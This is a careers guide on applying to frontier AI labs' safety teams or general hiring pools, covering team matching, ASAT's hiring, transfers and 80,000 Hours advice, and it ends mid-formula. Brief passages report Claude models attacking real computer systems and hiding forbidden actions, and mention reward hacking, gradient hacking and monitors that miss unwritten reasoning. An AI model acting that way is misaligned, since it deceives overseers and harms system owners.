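# Applying to an AI lab's safety team or to its general hiring pool

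## How labs hire, and when the team is decided

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier AI labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Each has safety teams, whose main task is to reduce severe risks from those models, such as a system that pursues goals its makers never intended. A safety team may work on alignment, which means getting a model to do what people want of it, or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Someone who wants to do this work at a lab can answer an advertisement for a named safety team or apply to the general pool, where the company assesses people for a type of job, such as software engineer, and decides the team later. Applicants in the general pool may end up on a team that does no safety work.

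An applicant who leaves the choice of team to chance will probably end up outside safety, since most jobs at these companies are not safety jobs. OpenAI advertised 724 jobs in July 2026, and its alphabetical list began with a robotics lab technician, a data-centre architect, abuse investigators and a sales director in Seoul. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* included openings for engineers to work on computing capacity, login systems and billing. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, goes further and argues that the vast majority of lab jobs mainly make the company more successful and hasten more powerful AI. It exempts technical safety research and engineering, some AI governance research, the design of rules for releasing models safely, and security work that protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained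 model) from theft. Some of these jobs are outside any safety team, so a job elsewhere in the company can still be useful for safety, but a person who wants to do alignment or interpretability research needs to be on the right team.

Job titles are a poor guide to the work. A research scientist proposes ideas and designs ways to test them; Google says its research scientists create experiments, build prototypes and design new architectures. A research engineer writes the code and runs the systems that experiments depend on, and often designs some of the experiments too. A software engineer builds and maintains systems, and can interview at Anthropic with no background in machine learning, according to *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, a 2026 guide from the mock-interview company interviewing.io. These roles overlap at the labs. *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic's careers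 page, says that its engineers "do lots of research" and its researchers do lots of engineering. It advises anyone with an engineering background to apply as an engineer, because they will perform better in the interviews. Despite its title, Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists openings for both research scientists and software engineers. The same title can also cover safety work on one team and capabilities work, which makes models more powerful, on another.

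### From application to offer

A general application starts with a CV. If the CV is good enough, a recruiter has a short call with the candidate, and the company then tests the candidate's skills, usually with a coding exercise. Those who pass go on to the final interviews, still called the "onsite" although most now happen by video. OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes four to six hours of final interviews with four to six people over one or two days. Anthropic typically holds five one-hour sessions, according to interviewing.io: two on coding and one each on past work, system design and the company's values.

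General hiring pools have one more stage, team matching. Kent Beck, a software engineer, defines it as a process in which the company decides whether to hire someone separately from which team they will join. When Beck arrived at Facebook in 2011, he had no team but had a good deal of control over which one to join. He writes that one theory in favour of team matching is that engineers work much better on a problem that excites them, and most can't know which problem that will be before they arrive. This theory has little force for someone who has already decided to work on AI safety. They gain little from the wider choice of teams but still face the uncertainty of being matched late.

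A company can fix the team in the advertisement, between the final interviews and the offer, or after the candidate has accepted. Google has done all three. Its 2026 advertisement for DeepMind's safety team specified the team from the start. The evidence for matching after acceptance is old. Welsh (2014), in *The Google career path, part 1*, described how Google usually matched new graduates with a bachelor's or master's degree to teams a few weeks before their start date, when they had already accepted the job. Welsh argued that it made sense to decide as late as possible because projects and hiring priorities shifted so quickly. Much of the work was also so confidential that Google could tell new hires little about a team until they joined.

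In more recent accounts, Google matches candidates with teams before making an offer. The fullest is Agbola's *Google Team Matching (process, timeline, questions to ask)*, which the coaching firm IGotAnOffer updated in June 2026. If a hiring committee approves the candidate after the interviews, the recruiter sends the candidate's CV and interview feedback to teams with an opening at the right level, and an interested manager talks with the candidate for 30 to 60 minutes. Both must agree to the match. Recruiters usually introduce one team at a time, so matching can take two or three weeks if it goes well and two or three months if it doesn't. Candidates who applied for a job on a particular team may skip this stage.

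The committee limits any one team's control over hiring. Google's *Hire by committee* explains that a hiring manager can reject any candidate but cannot give final approval alone. Four or five employees make that decision, usually by consensus, and they look for people who will be good for Google as a whole and might later fill roles that do not yet exist.

Accounts of the order differ. *Google software engineer interview*, by Exponent, another firm that prepares candidates, puts the match before the final committee review. In *A Senior Engineer’s Guide to Google’s Interview Process and Questions*, interviewing.io describes a central process in which candidates do not meet their future colleagues, but also reports trials in which a manager picks a candidate for a team before the interviews begin. Google's practice probably varies between teams, as Agbola says that some managers with a specific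 opening run the match before the onsite.

None of this automatically applies to DeepMind, although Google owns it. Google DeepMind's candidate guide, from about late 2025, lists four stages (initial interviews, skills interviews, final interviews, then decision and offer) and an expected length of four to ten weeks. It does not list team matching as a stage. According to the guide, separate teams manage interviews at Google and DeepMind, and DeepMind asks anyone interviewing at both to tell its recruiter. On that basis, a person in Google's general pool is not a candidate for DeepMind or its safety team.

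The separation between DeepMind's hiring and Google's may be weakening. By April 2026, Google DeepMind's careers page, *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*, carried a notice that the lab's open roles were moving to Google Careers. In July, Google listed the advertisement for DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) among its own jobs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The notice covers where the lab advertises but not who runs the interviews. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, put a set of team-matching interviews at the end of ASAT's own hiring round, so the four-stage outline does not prove that DeepMind does no matching.

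OpenAI's guide lists five steps: application and CV review, introductory calls, a skills assessment, final interviews, and a decision. It has no team-matching stage either, and OpenAI advises candidates to read its recent work, especially work "related to the team you are interviewing for". Its job list also shows a team beside each post. This suggests that OpenAI normally fixes the team in the advertisement. However, Exponent's *OpenAI interview process* places team matching "usually" at the very end. OpenAI's own account deserves more weight, though the company presents it only as an example and warns that a candidate's experience may differ. Both could be right if a team is sometimes large enough to need a second round of sorting. An applicant can reasonably assume they would join the advertised team, but would do well to confirm this before the final interviews.

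Anthropic does not say on its careers page when it matches candidates to teams, but its job advertisement for a recruiter lists team matching among the things to work out with hiring managers. After talking to Anthropic engineers in 2026, interviewing.io placed the match after the onsite, in a process that takes about three to four weeks overall. A candidate's report from 2025 fits that order. Neither source puts matching after the offer, so a general candidate at Anthropic probably learns the team before having to accept, but only after doing all the interviews.

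### What a match can lead to

A candidate who reaches this stage may end on a safety team, on another team, or with no team and therefore no job. None of the three labs' hiring guides gives the share of general candidates who end on a safety team, so an applicant has no base rate to work from. (Whether a post on another team is worth taking is a question in its own right.)

Candidates can pass every test and still get no offer because they find no team, which people new to team matching may not expect. According to Agbola, many Google candidates report this. The committee's approval typically lasts about 12 months, though some recruiters have told candidates otherwise, and a candidate who finds no team in that time has to reapply.

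Taro's *Software Engineer Interview Experience* (2025), on a website that collects such reports, gives one candidate's account of applying to Anthropic. The candidate found the technical interviews fair and the interviewers friendly. The reference check and team matching then took more than three weeks, with little word from the recruiter despite repeated emails, and Anthropic finally turned the candidate down because it could not find a match. The candidate mainly complained that Anthropic had not explained this stage beforehand, so applicants could not decide whether to invest the time. We can't tell from one anonymous report how often this happens, and the 30 reports behind the site's statistics for this job are not a fair sample of applicants, because none came from a successful candidate. But if the account is accurate, passing Anthropic's interviews does not guarantee a job.

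Candidates can also be lost much earlier, when they answer an advertisement that has no vacancy behind it. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* is an evergreen posting, meaning one that a company keeps open all the time. Anthropic says that it receives many applications and that candidates may not hear back if no team has a suitable opening. It adds that it may advertise for particular teams separately, and that those teams "will give preference to candidates who apply to the team-specific postings". This is the most direct official statement from the three labs on which route to choose, and it favours applying to a named team.

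The sample projects in the posting include speeding up a new attention mechanism (the part of a language model that relates words to one another), comparing how much computation two model designs need, and spreading a training run over thousands of chips. One project, an interactive picture of attention inside a language model, is close to interpretability. Most of the others would help to build larger models faster. Someone who answers this posting hoping to do safety work is relying on team matching to place them on other projects.

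A lab may advertise a specific team even when that team isn't hiring. In an advertisement for its Model Evaluations team, Anthropic said it was not actively hiring for the team and was keeping the notice up to collect expressions of interest. A direct applicant can check for a line like that before putting time into an application.

Companies may also steer direct applicants towards other roles. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting, during the application process, that people who applied for risk-reducing roles try out for other ones. It mentions this only in a parenthesis, without naming companies or giving numbers, so the remark is evidence that this happens, but not of how often or where. The reason can be innocent. Google tells applicants that its recruiters may contact them about a different post that suits their skills, and a recruiter with far more vacancies in infrastructure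 than in safety will naturally think of infrastructure. The effect on the candidate is the same either way. 80,000 Hours advises people to notice when a company is guiding them towards a role they think is harmful, and to act on it.

### Waiting periods and limits

At Anthropic, a candidate who makes a poor first choice usually can't try again the next month. The company welcomes a new application after 12 months, or sooner if the person's experience or skills have materially changed, and its evergreen posting suggests reapplying only once a year. The published rule doesn't distinguish between reapplying for the same post and applying for a different one. Read strictly, someone who fails a general interview in January could miss a safety team's opening in June. It is also unclear whether a person who passed the interviews but found no team has to wait. Anthropic's careers page neither allows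 nor forbids several applications at once.

Google lets people apply to up to three jobs in any 30 days and requires them to wait 90 days before reapplying for the same job, according to its *Apply for a job* page. But Google finds that people who reapply for technical roles do best after another 12 to 18 months of experience, and in its research careers FAQ it asks engineers to wait a year. Applicants cannot withdraw a submitted application on the site, so a careless one may count toward the limit of three. A Google interviewer told interviewing.io that three failures in five years lead to a block, but this is one employee's recollection, and Google's help page contains no such rule.

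DeepMind's posts are moving to Google Careers, so its applicants probably now come under the same limits. The limit of three applications a month lets a candidate apply for both the safety team and a general engineering post. But in the central process, according to interviewing.io, a candidate cannot interview with several teams at the same time.

OpenAI invites people to apply to "positions that interest you", and its guide sets no limit on applications and no waiting period, though OpenAI may have internal rules. Based on the published terms, the first choice matters most at Anthropic, where it can mean waiting a year to apply again.

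### What to ask a recruiter

All three labs leave room for questions during the process, and the best time to ask about teams is on the first call, before the long interviews. The candidate can ask which teams are currently hiring for the post and whether any of them is a safety team. A reply like "We have lots of teams" doesn't answer the question. If the recruiter can't name a safety team with an opening, the candidate is in effect applying for a different kind of job and can decide whether to continue on that basis.

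Labs differ in who matches candidates to teams. At Google the recruiter chooses which managers see a candidate's file, so a candidate who prefers safety work has to tell the recruiter early and plainly. Where a hiring manager decides, a conversation with that manager before the final interviews is worth more than any assurance from a recruiter. Agbola recommends asking when the team was last reorganised and whether another change is coming, and the manager is the person to ask. Reorganisation is a real concern for safety teams. 80,000 Hours recounts that OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024 after several senior staff resigned.

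A candidate should ask whether the company will name the team in writing before they have to accept, and whether it can change the team between acceptance and the first day. A spoken assurance on a call is weaker than a line in the offer letter. If the company will not put the team in writing, the candidate should treat it as undecided.

The last question is whether a candidate can decline a team match and stay in the process. At Google they can, according to Agbola, though a candidate who turns down too many teams can quietly lose priority. The recruiter should be able to say how many refusals are safe and how long a passing interview result remains valid. Anthropic candidates may also want to ask whether leaving the process without a team starts the 12-month wait.

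## Applying directly to a safety team

Candidates who apply to a named safety team can be fairly sure where they will work if hired, but they have to meet that team's own requirements. The July 2026 hiring round at Google DeepMind's ASAT is a useful example because the team explained each stage and what it wanted from applicants. Rohin Shah leads ASAT, which tries to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future.

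### ASAT's July 2026 round

ASAT was hiring for several roles across all its research areas, with separate application forms for the United States and the United Kingdom. It thinks of each role as "member of technical staff", though some people lean towards engineering and others towards science. The team is flexible about location but expects most people to work best in San Francisco or London.

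Farquhar and Shah strongly encourage applicants to attach a note with one paragraph on why they would suit the team and one on why they want to join it. They ask for blunt language, accept bullet points and promise that a person will read the note. The team then screens the notes and CVs. A CV often can't show whether someone cares about extreme risks from AI, so anyone whose past jobs were unrelated to those risks needs to explain why they want to change direction.

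Those who pass have a short screening interview on a few things that matter to the team. It is designed so that long practice helps little, and it includes no puzzles from LeetCode, a website of short programming exercises that many engineers use to prepare for interviews. Fairly few candidates go on to about four remote interviews on a range of topics, and very few reach the team-matching interviews. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

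It is unclear which teams take part in the matching. In this round, DeepMind is recruiting one broad type of employee for every area of ASAT, so it probably uses the interviews to match people with groups within ASAT, but other DeepMind teams could be involved. A candidate who reaches these interviews should ask which teams are included, since a match outside ASAT might not be a safety job.

Google DeepMind tells candidates in its general guide not to use AI in live interviews or interview tasks unless told otherwise. ASAT, however, allows unlimited use of coding agents, AI programs that write and run code on instruction, in all its engineering interviews. It expects most people who choose not to use them to fail, so someone who prepared from the guide alone would practise the wrong skill. ASAT mostly cares how productive a person will be with a strong agent, so it makes sense to practise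 giving an agent an unfamiliar task and catching its mistakes.

Older accounts of DeepMind's safety interviews are also a poor guide. In 2022, when Shah was recruiting for one of the teams that later became ASAT, all the jobs were in London and candidates went through the standard DeepMind process, which included factual questions on mathematics, statistics and machine learning. Shah told one applicant that the recruiters probably knew more about that stage than Shah did.

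### What ASAT looks for

ASAT especially wants people who show initiative, work well with others and share its view of the stakes. Its members believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to act, though they disagree on the details and on the best plan.

The team has used this last criterion to reject people for years. In 2022 the application form had separate questions about motives and research interests. Shah told an applicant that the cover letter was optional, and that the questions were there because without them people often sent no letter, or one that didn't address the topic. Shah then couldn't tell people who hadn't bothered to explain their interest in alignment from people who had none, and there were so many applications that the team had to filter out the second group before interviews. The note in the 2026 round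 seems to serve the same purpose, so a strong engineer who skips it and relies on their CV takes a serious risk.

Farquhar and Shah also want candidates who broadly like ASAT's approach to research. The team would rather produce evidence on disputed questions than do advocacy, and it plans for AI systems much more capable than today's. They admit that this focus on future systems has probably made ASAT late to some useful work on present ones. Someone who mainly wants to fix problems in current products may fit better elsewhere.

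Applicants can care about the risks without being experts on them. In its 2025 round, the team said it did not expect applicants to have read hundreds of papers and blog posts or to have a plan for solving alignment. Interviewers might ask whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would "gradient hack", which means behaving in a certain way during training to control how the training changes it. The question has no correct answer because it leaves too much unspecified. The interviewers wanted to see how candidates would reason about a confusing problem, and candidates could ask what the term meant.

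The team didn't expect a PhD for engineering roles in 2025 either. Even candidates for research scientist roles could show comparable research skill instead. The team added that people often overestimate what it is looking for, so someone who feels underqualified may still be a fit.

The demand for engineering skill has grown. In 2022, Shah could imagine hiring someone who did okay in the machine learning interview and badly in the coding interview, if their past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning. By July 2026, ASAT required its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, and some of its roles depended more on engineering than on research experience.

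Shah explained the change in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 4 December 2025. The team has plenty of ideas and knows what to do, but getting a safety measure into Gemini, Google's main AI model, is hard. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as running fast and speaking many languages, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something else. So over the previous year or two, ASAT had come to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. This puts more weight on software engineering relative to machine learning research. Research judgement still matters, because someone has to build the tests that show whether a measure works.

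### Research record, engineering and contacts

Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that labs care most about research ability, especially proven research experience, and about engineering skill.

Nanda uses "engineering skill" to mean the ability to work in a huge codebase that hundreds of people have built and nobody can keep in their head at once, not the ability to solve LeetCode puzzles. It includes knowing when to dig into the details of a fault and when to leave them alone. This is hard to learn outside a large technology company, though a fantastic researcher can do without it. Nanda also values skill at debugging machine learning code, which often performs badly without giving any error message. Coding agents are taking over some of this work, but Nanda expects the more senior skills to stay useful for substantially longer.

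For research, Nanda describes a paper as "a portable credential". If the work is good and people have time to recognize that, they don't mind whether the author wrote it during a prestigious PhD or alone. A well-known university lab mainly helps by making people more likely to read the work. Papers relevant to frontier language models count for more. Nanda has only an undergraduate degree, and persuaded a recent hire, Josh Engels, to leave a PhD in interpretability a few years early to join the team.

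Nanda stresses a research record and Shah calls for people who implement things, but they are largely describing different jobs. An experienced software engineer with no papers has a reasonable case for ASAT's engineering roles. Someone with good papers who has only written small experimental programs should lead with the papers and expect the interviews to expose their limited engineering experience.

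Nanda also recommends contacting people at the lab when applying to an advertised job. This often fails because lab staff get a lot of email, but Nanda thinks it is extremely useful on average. Applicants tend to write to the head of the team, who is least likely to answer. Someone who joined in the past six months, or the first author of a paper, has more time. The message should be short, put the applicant's most impressive work near the top, and ask something the recipient can answer in a minute. Shah told 80,000 Hours that people who email the head of ASAT probably won't get much of a reply, and readers of the July 2026 post are asked to leave questions as public comments instead.

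A team member who replies helpfully won't necessarily refer the applicant. Under Google DeepMind's rules, employees can refer only people whose work they can vouch for, not someone who has merely contacted them online. An applicant can realistically hope that somebody on the team will know their work when the application arrives.

### Safety postings at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI advertise similar jobs but ask for different backgrounds. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), which a job board dated to 30 June, describes work such as testing Anthropic's safety techniques by training models to get around them. Applicants need significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience of empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety research. Published papers are a bonus. Anthropic conducts all the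 interviews in Python and prefers candidates in the San Francisco Bay Area.

OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* role is on a team that trains models to follow users' intent and to report their own mistakes honestly. OpenAI looks for strong hands-on experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models, mathematical rigour and a high degree of independence. It also looks for a record in technical problem solving, such as in programming contests or mathematics competitions. A general software engineer with a side project in AI safety therefore has a better case at Anthropic. Someone who has trained large models but never worked on safety may do better at OpenAI, which doesn't list familiarity with safety research among its criteria.

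OpenAI wants applicants who care about building trustworthy AI and want to make concrete progress on alignment. For its *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* job, which involves studying whether people can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, it asks for a deep interest in model behaviour, alignment or interpretability. It welcomes direct experience of interpreting such reasoning but doesn't require it. Anthropic asks its alignment applicants to care about the impacts of AI. Neither company requires belief in extreme risk as openly as ASAT does, although interviewers may look for more than an advertisement lists.

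Candidates who apply directly to a safety team may still have to choose among teams. Anthropic has also advertised its alignment job as *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, with nearly the same text and a form that required applicants to select the teams or projects that most interested them. If none of those teams was hiring, Anthropic would not proceed with the application, though it might get in touch later. It is therefore safer for candidates to select several teams they would be willing to join, since choosing only a favourite could end the application before anyone has assessed their skills.

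Experience requirements can also be high. For its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* role, Anthropic looks for at least five to ten years of building software, plus some empirical AI research. It tells people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, so this is not a strict minimum, but a new graduate would be competing with people who have far more experience.

### Few openings

Applicants who want to join a particular safety team may have to wait for it to hire. In 2022 and 2025, DeepMind's safety researchers told applicants that they would probably not run another public hiring round that year. In December 2025, Shah told 80,000 Hours that ASAT had a couple of roles open and was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI.

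Shah also expected fewer open calls in future because a flood of AI-assisted applications had made screening laborious. The team had tried adding a test to its form to catch AI, but the test also tricked perhaps 5% of human applicants. ASAT still held an open round for multiple roles seven months later, so the forecast is a weak reason to give up on applying directly. Shah suggested a form where people could register their interest and hear about new roles by email, which takes very little effort.

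It also helps to look at teams without "safety" in their names. At the time of the interview, DeepMind's security team was hiring engineers for AI control, which means monitoring and restricting AI systems so that they can't do serious harm even if their goals are wrong. Shah called it a hugely impactful job that would involve working closely with ASAT. Engineers could apply for it directly instead of going through a general hiring pool.

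None of the three labs gives an acceptance rate for its safety teams, but the careers of people Nanda has mentored offer a rough sense of the competition. Nanda had supervised about 50 people over four years, many of them through MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. By September 2025, about seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies, according to the 80,000 Hours interview. This isn't a success rate, because some were still in training and others had chosen government or other work. Still, a leading researcher had selected and trained these people, and most of them were not at a lab.

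### Work that changes after hiring

A candidate who joins a safety team may not get to work on the project that attracted them. Farquhar and Shah warn that two of ASAT's newer areas, deep alignment and stress testing, are likely to change more than the rest. Most of ASAT's research on AI control, a more established area, has relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the team now intends to focus more on cases where that reasoning no longer reveals what the model is doing. The team will also spend a growing share of its effort putting research into practice, so a researcher who joins to explore new ideas may spend more time on implementation than they expected.

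Interpretability has changed more sharply. In *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, Anthropic told applicants that the team was working to reverse-engineer trained models because it believed that understanding their mechanisms was the most robust way to make advanced AI safe. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year and that it now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

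Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that only read text may miss more. Claude models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed people to investigate why. A researcher who had joined to work out the complete mechanism of a neural network could find the team asking them to do quite different work, though still for safety.

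DeepMind's interpretability researchers had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Nanda and six others, describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well. A team's manager can also change. Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and Nanda took over.

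The larger danger is that the lab will disband the team, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team in 2024. OpenAI has continued to hire for alignment, and both of the research jobs described above are on its Alignment team. But its advertisement for the job of *Research Program Manager, Alignment* includes OpenAI's warning that the team's priorities change with evidence, risks and "organizational needs". New evidence is a good reason to change them, but organisational needs could include commercial ones, and a candidate cannot tell from an advertisement how often those determine the team's priorities. It is worth asking the hiring manager which projects the team has dropped in the past year, why, and what the people on them do now.

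## Taking a post on another team

Someone who applies through the general pool and is matched with a team outside safety may still be right to accept, if they have a good chance of moving to a safety team later or if the job does enough good in the meantime. The labs publish very little about transfers, and advisers disagree sharply about the effects of such jobs.

### Moving to a safety team later

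The most encouraging evidence on transfers is an invitation from Neel Nanda. In the September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said ASAT had recently started a small engineering team, run by Vikrant Varma, to speed up everyone else's research. At Varma's request, Nanda invited engineers who work quickly and competently in deep, complex codebases to get in touch by email, "especially if you work at Google". Nanda said such engineers could have a pretty big impact even if they knew nothing about research or machine learning.

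This suggests that a Google software engineer could move into safety on engineering skill alone. But Nanda didn't promise anyone a transfer, and the invitation is more than a year old. In their July 2026 hiring post, Farquhar and Shah don't mention internal transfers and discourage individual emails. A Google employee would need to check whether Varma's team still has room.

In *Switching to AI safety*, Irpan (2024) describes moving to Google DeepMind's safety team after eight years in robotics. Irpan had followed AI safety for a while, and planned to start on projects that drew on past expertise while catching up on the rest. The post doesn't explain how Irpan arranged the transfer or whether there were interviews. Irpan was one of the most senior people on the robotics team, so a new hire can't assume that moving would be as easy.

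Google's *Internal mobility*, a 2019 interview with Alison Agüero Dooley, an employee who moved into product management, describes the steps in more detail. Agüero Dooley talked informally with colleagues, set up alerts on the internal job site and interviewed for a few roles without getting any. Months later, a role opened on a team that already worked closely with Agüero Dooley and whose lead knew about the hoped-for move. On this account, Google employees apply and interview for internal jobs much as outsiders do, and Google can turn them down. Their advantage is that the team may already know their work.

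It therefore matters which other team a person joins. In *How do I Optimize Team-Matching at Google*, a 24-year-old physicist with an offer from Google asked an online forum which team would best prepare them for alignment research. They had been looking for interesting papers on Google's AI blog and suggesting the teams behind them to the recruiter. Nobody answered. One reasonable answer is a team that safety researchers have to work with, such as one that maintains the code for running Gemini. Nanda describes how everyone else who depends on that code can resist a change to it, and an engineer who had maintained it would know their concerns. Unfortunately, such a job may also do a lot to make Google's models more powerful.

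Anthropic may not have had a settled transfer system until recently. In an undated advertisement that has since closed, it sought an *Internal Mobility Program Manager* to build its transfer programme "from the ground up" and track how well it worked. Google and Anthropic don't seem to publish how many employees move to safety teams, or how long new hires have to wait before trying to transfer. Anyone counting on a transfer would benefit from asking the recruiter about the waiting period, and asking the safety team whether anyone has joined it from inside the company in the past year.

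### 80,000 Hours on non-safety jobs

80,000 Hours recommends avoiding jobs that mainly advance the company or its models, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". It applies this advice to jobs in product, sales, communications, HR and operations as well as research, because anything that hastens powerful AI leaves less time to make it safe.

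80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs do more harm than others. It thinks training larger models on more data hastens powerful AI the most, while fine-tuning finished models and building applications hasten it less. That ranking dates from 2024. Labs now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning after the initial training, so a job in this later stage is not a safe choice just because it involves no scaling. 80,000 Hours also guesses that some support jobs are helpful, such as an operations post that helps a safety team coordinate with the rest of the company.

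It also grants that lab jobs are among the best ways to build career capital, the skills, contacts and credentials that help a person do more later. Early in a career this can matter more than the direct effects of the work, since a junior employee has little influence and many years to use what they learn. But people can also learn machine learning at companies that build AI products without advancing the state of the art, and software engineering at any large technology firm, so only what a lab teaches beyond that counts as a gain from working there.

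The job can also become hard to leave. Labs pay well and often reward people for staying, and some employees stay longer than they think they should. Social pressure from colleagues alone can gradually change a person's views on risk. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to stay ready to quit by keeping money and friends outside the company and regularly asking whether they could still switch jobs. Someone who accepts in the hope of a transfer could also set a date to leave if it hasn't happened.

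80,000 Hours last revised this advice substantially in August 2024. Its newer page, *What should you do next?*, cites sources from 2026 and tells people at frontier labs, or about to join one, that they have rare influence which may soon disappear. It doesn't address whether to take a non-safety job. Two of its three examples, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance and policy at OpenAI and did the work it highlights after leaving, so their careers are weak evidence of what an infrastructure engineer could achieve.

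### How much harm one more worker does

Before publishing the first version of this advice in June 2023, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. *Anonymous advice* prints the eleven replies in full. They range from near-total opposition to the view that people worry too much about this.

Two of the experts argue that one more worker adds little to AI progress. One notes that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would be an increase of about 1/6,000. This expert expects the benefits to be much larger, because that person could gain influence inside a lab or lead a new area of safety research. The other thinks that speeding up AI is bad, but that a single engineer's effect is usually small and easy to outweigh.

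A third expert disagrees, because AI talent is so concentrated that top researchers and engineers each account for a lot of the progress. On this view, a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both slows capabilities and speeds up safety. The 1/6,000 figure also weights all authors equally and counts a whole research field, most of which doesn't build frontier models. Even a small share of a very large harm can be large. The argument based on that figure works best for a junior engineer of ordinary ability, but that person probably won't lead a new area of safety research either.

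80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, and it recommends trying hard to build the same skills elsewhere. It doesn't rule out that the argument is sometimes right. It is more dismissive of the related claim that someone else would do the job anyway. A job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. The labs' high salaries and fast hiring also suggest that they are short of talent.

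The strongest opponents in *Anonymous advice* think the harm far outweighs any benefit. One says that capabilities work mainly hastens "the destruction of everything", and makes an exception only for work done in strict privacy by a team that understands the danger. Another says nobody has a plan for surviving AGI, and tells people to take jobs only at companies that neither advance the frontier nor draw more people into the field.

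Other experts care more about the particular job. One would avoid work on the bottlenecks to AGI, such as making large models more efficient to train, even if it would help the person's career. The exception is work that clearly benefits alignment or has careful safeguards. Several of the sample projects in Anthropic's evergreen posting, such as speeding up attention, seem close to the work this expert would avoid. The same expert thinks work only loosely related to AGI needs much less scrutiny.

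Two experts lean towards taking a job to build skills. One says that people early in their careers should probably take one if the lab suits them best, since what they learn will probably do more good than their junior work does harm. This expert advises asking specifically about the safety teams, and expects that people can often steer a job towards safety projects. The danger is that they grow comfortable, keep getting promoted and never move. The other expert favours such a job for people who keep reading about AI risk and stay friends with people who worry about it, and opposes it for those who don't.

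80,000 Hours chose people with a range of views and half of them didn't reply, so these answers aren't a representative poll. They are also more than three years old. Anyone who expects AGI soon should now give less weight to skills that would take years to turn into safety work.

### The objection to career capital

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that 80,000 Hours' guidelines were very wrong on this point. He thinks it is very reasonable to take a safety job at a lab after checking that the lab does legitimate safety work that won't in effect become capabilities work. But he says that taking a job directly building the dangerous systems at OpenAI or DeepMind, for career capital or influence, is "very clearly the thing to not do". He says that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, do that work, and that anyone who needs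 experience with AI can get it elsewhere.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because 80,000 Hours also tells most people to avoid capabilities jobs. It allows exceptions, but Mowshowitz allows almost none for anyone who takes the danger as seriously as he does. The objection is strongest against jobs that directly improve frontier models and weaker against jobs in billing or login systems, though 80,000 Hours would still count those as helping the company succeed.

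Critics have also attacked 80,000 Hours for advertising lab jobs at all. In 2023, one critic wrote to its staff about listings at OpenAI and Anthropic that included IT support and product management, and later made the complaint public. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original article on lab jobs, replied that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for the listings. 80,000 Hours removed two of the disputed listings, one for a software engineer and one for a prompt engineer. It also restored the job board's links to its article after deleting them by accident.

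Hilton was relying on the 2023 version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, which said the top labs seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". By August 2024, 80,000 Hours was warning readers about OpenAI's leadership and its support for safety staff. A listing on the job board is therefore not a recommendation that a particular reader take the job.

### Joining with a plan

Some people think that because they care about safety, working at a frontier lab will make things better. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this is "probably better than nothing in general", but that people can do much better with a plan. The remark was about lab jobs in general, so it only weakly supports taking a capabilities job.

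Most people who improve safety at DeepMind do research and engineering that helps a few senior people make the case for safer choices, according to Nanda. For example, they might reduce the resources a safety technique needs, or write the code themselves so that a busy team only has to accept it. A safety team is the easiest place to do this work. Two less common plans are to become very good at getting things done in a large organisation and to become a technical expert whom decision-makers trust.

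Someone on another team would need to find work that is useful both to that team and to safety. Nanda's example is monitoring a model's written reasoning for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. A product team would want this for its own reasons, and the same system could later look for more dangerous behaviour. Nanda suggested this route for labs with less interest in safety, and thinks it suits people who can find their own opportunities, work happily with colleagues they disagree with, and keep their own views when nobody around them shares them. Nanda finds this last part hard, and says that anyone who is no better at it probably shouldn't take such a post.

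Before accepting, a candidate could test their plan by naming one safety project they could do in the job and one safety researcher who would want the result. If they can't, they are probably relying on a later transfer to the safety team.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A small calculation can show how the chance of a transfer and the value of the other job affect the choice. All the numbers are invented, so readers should substitute their own.

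Let a safety post be worth 1 and the candidate's best alternative, such as their current job, be worth 0. A post with a negative value is worse than the alternative. A direct application has a probability d = 0.03 of succeeding, so the direct route is worth 0.03.

A general application brings an offer with chance g = 0.06, and the offer is for a safety team with chance m = 0.15. Otherwise the person joins another team. From there they transfer to a safety team with chance t = 0.2, and if they don't, staying on the other team is worth v. The post on the other team is therefore worth

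w = t + (1 − t)v.

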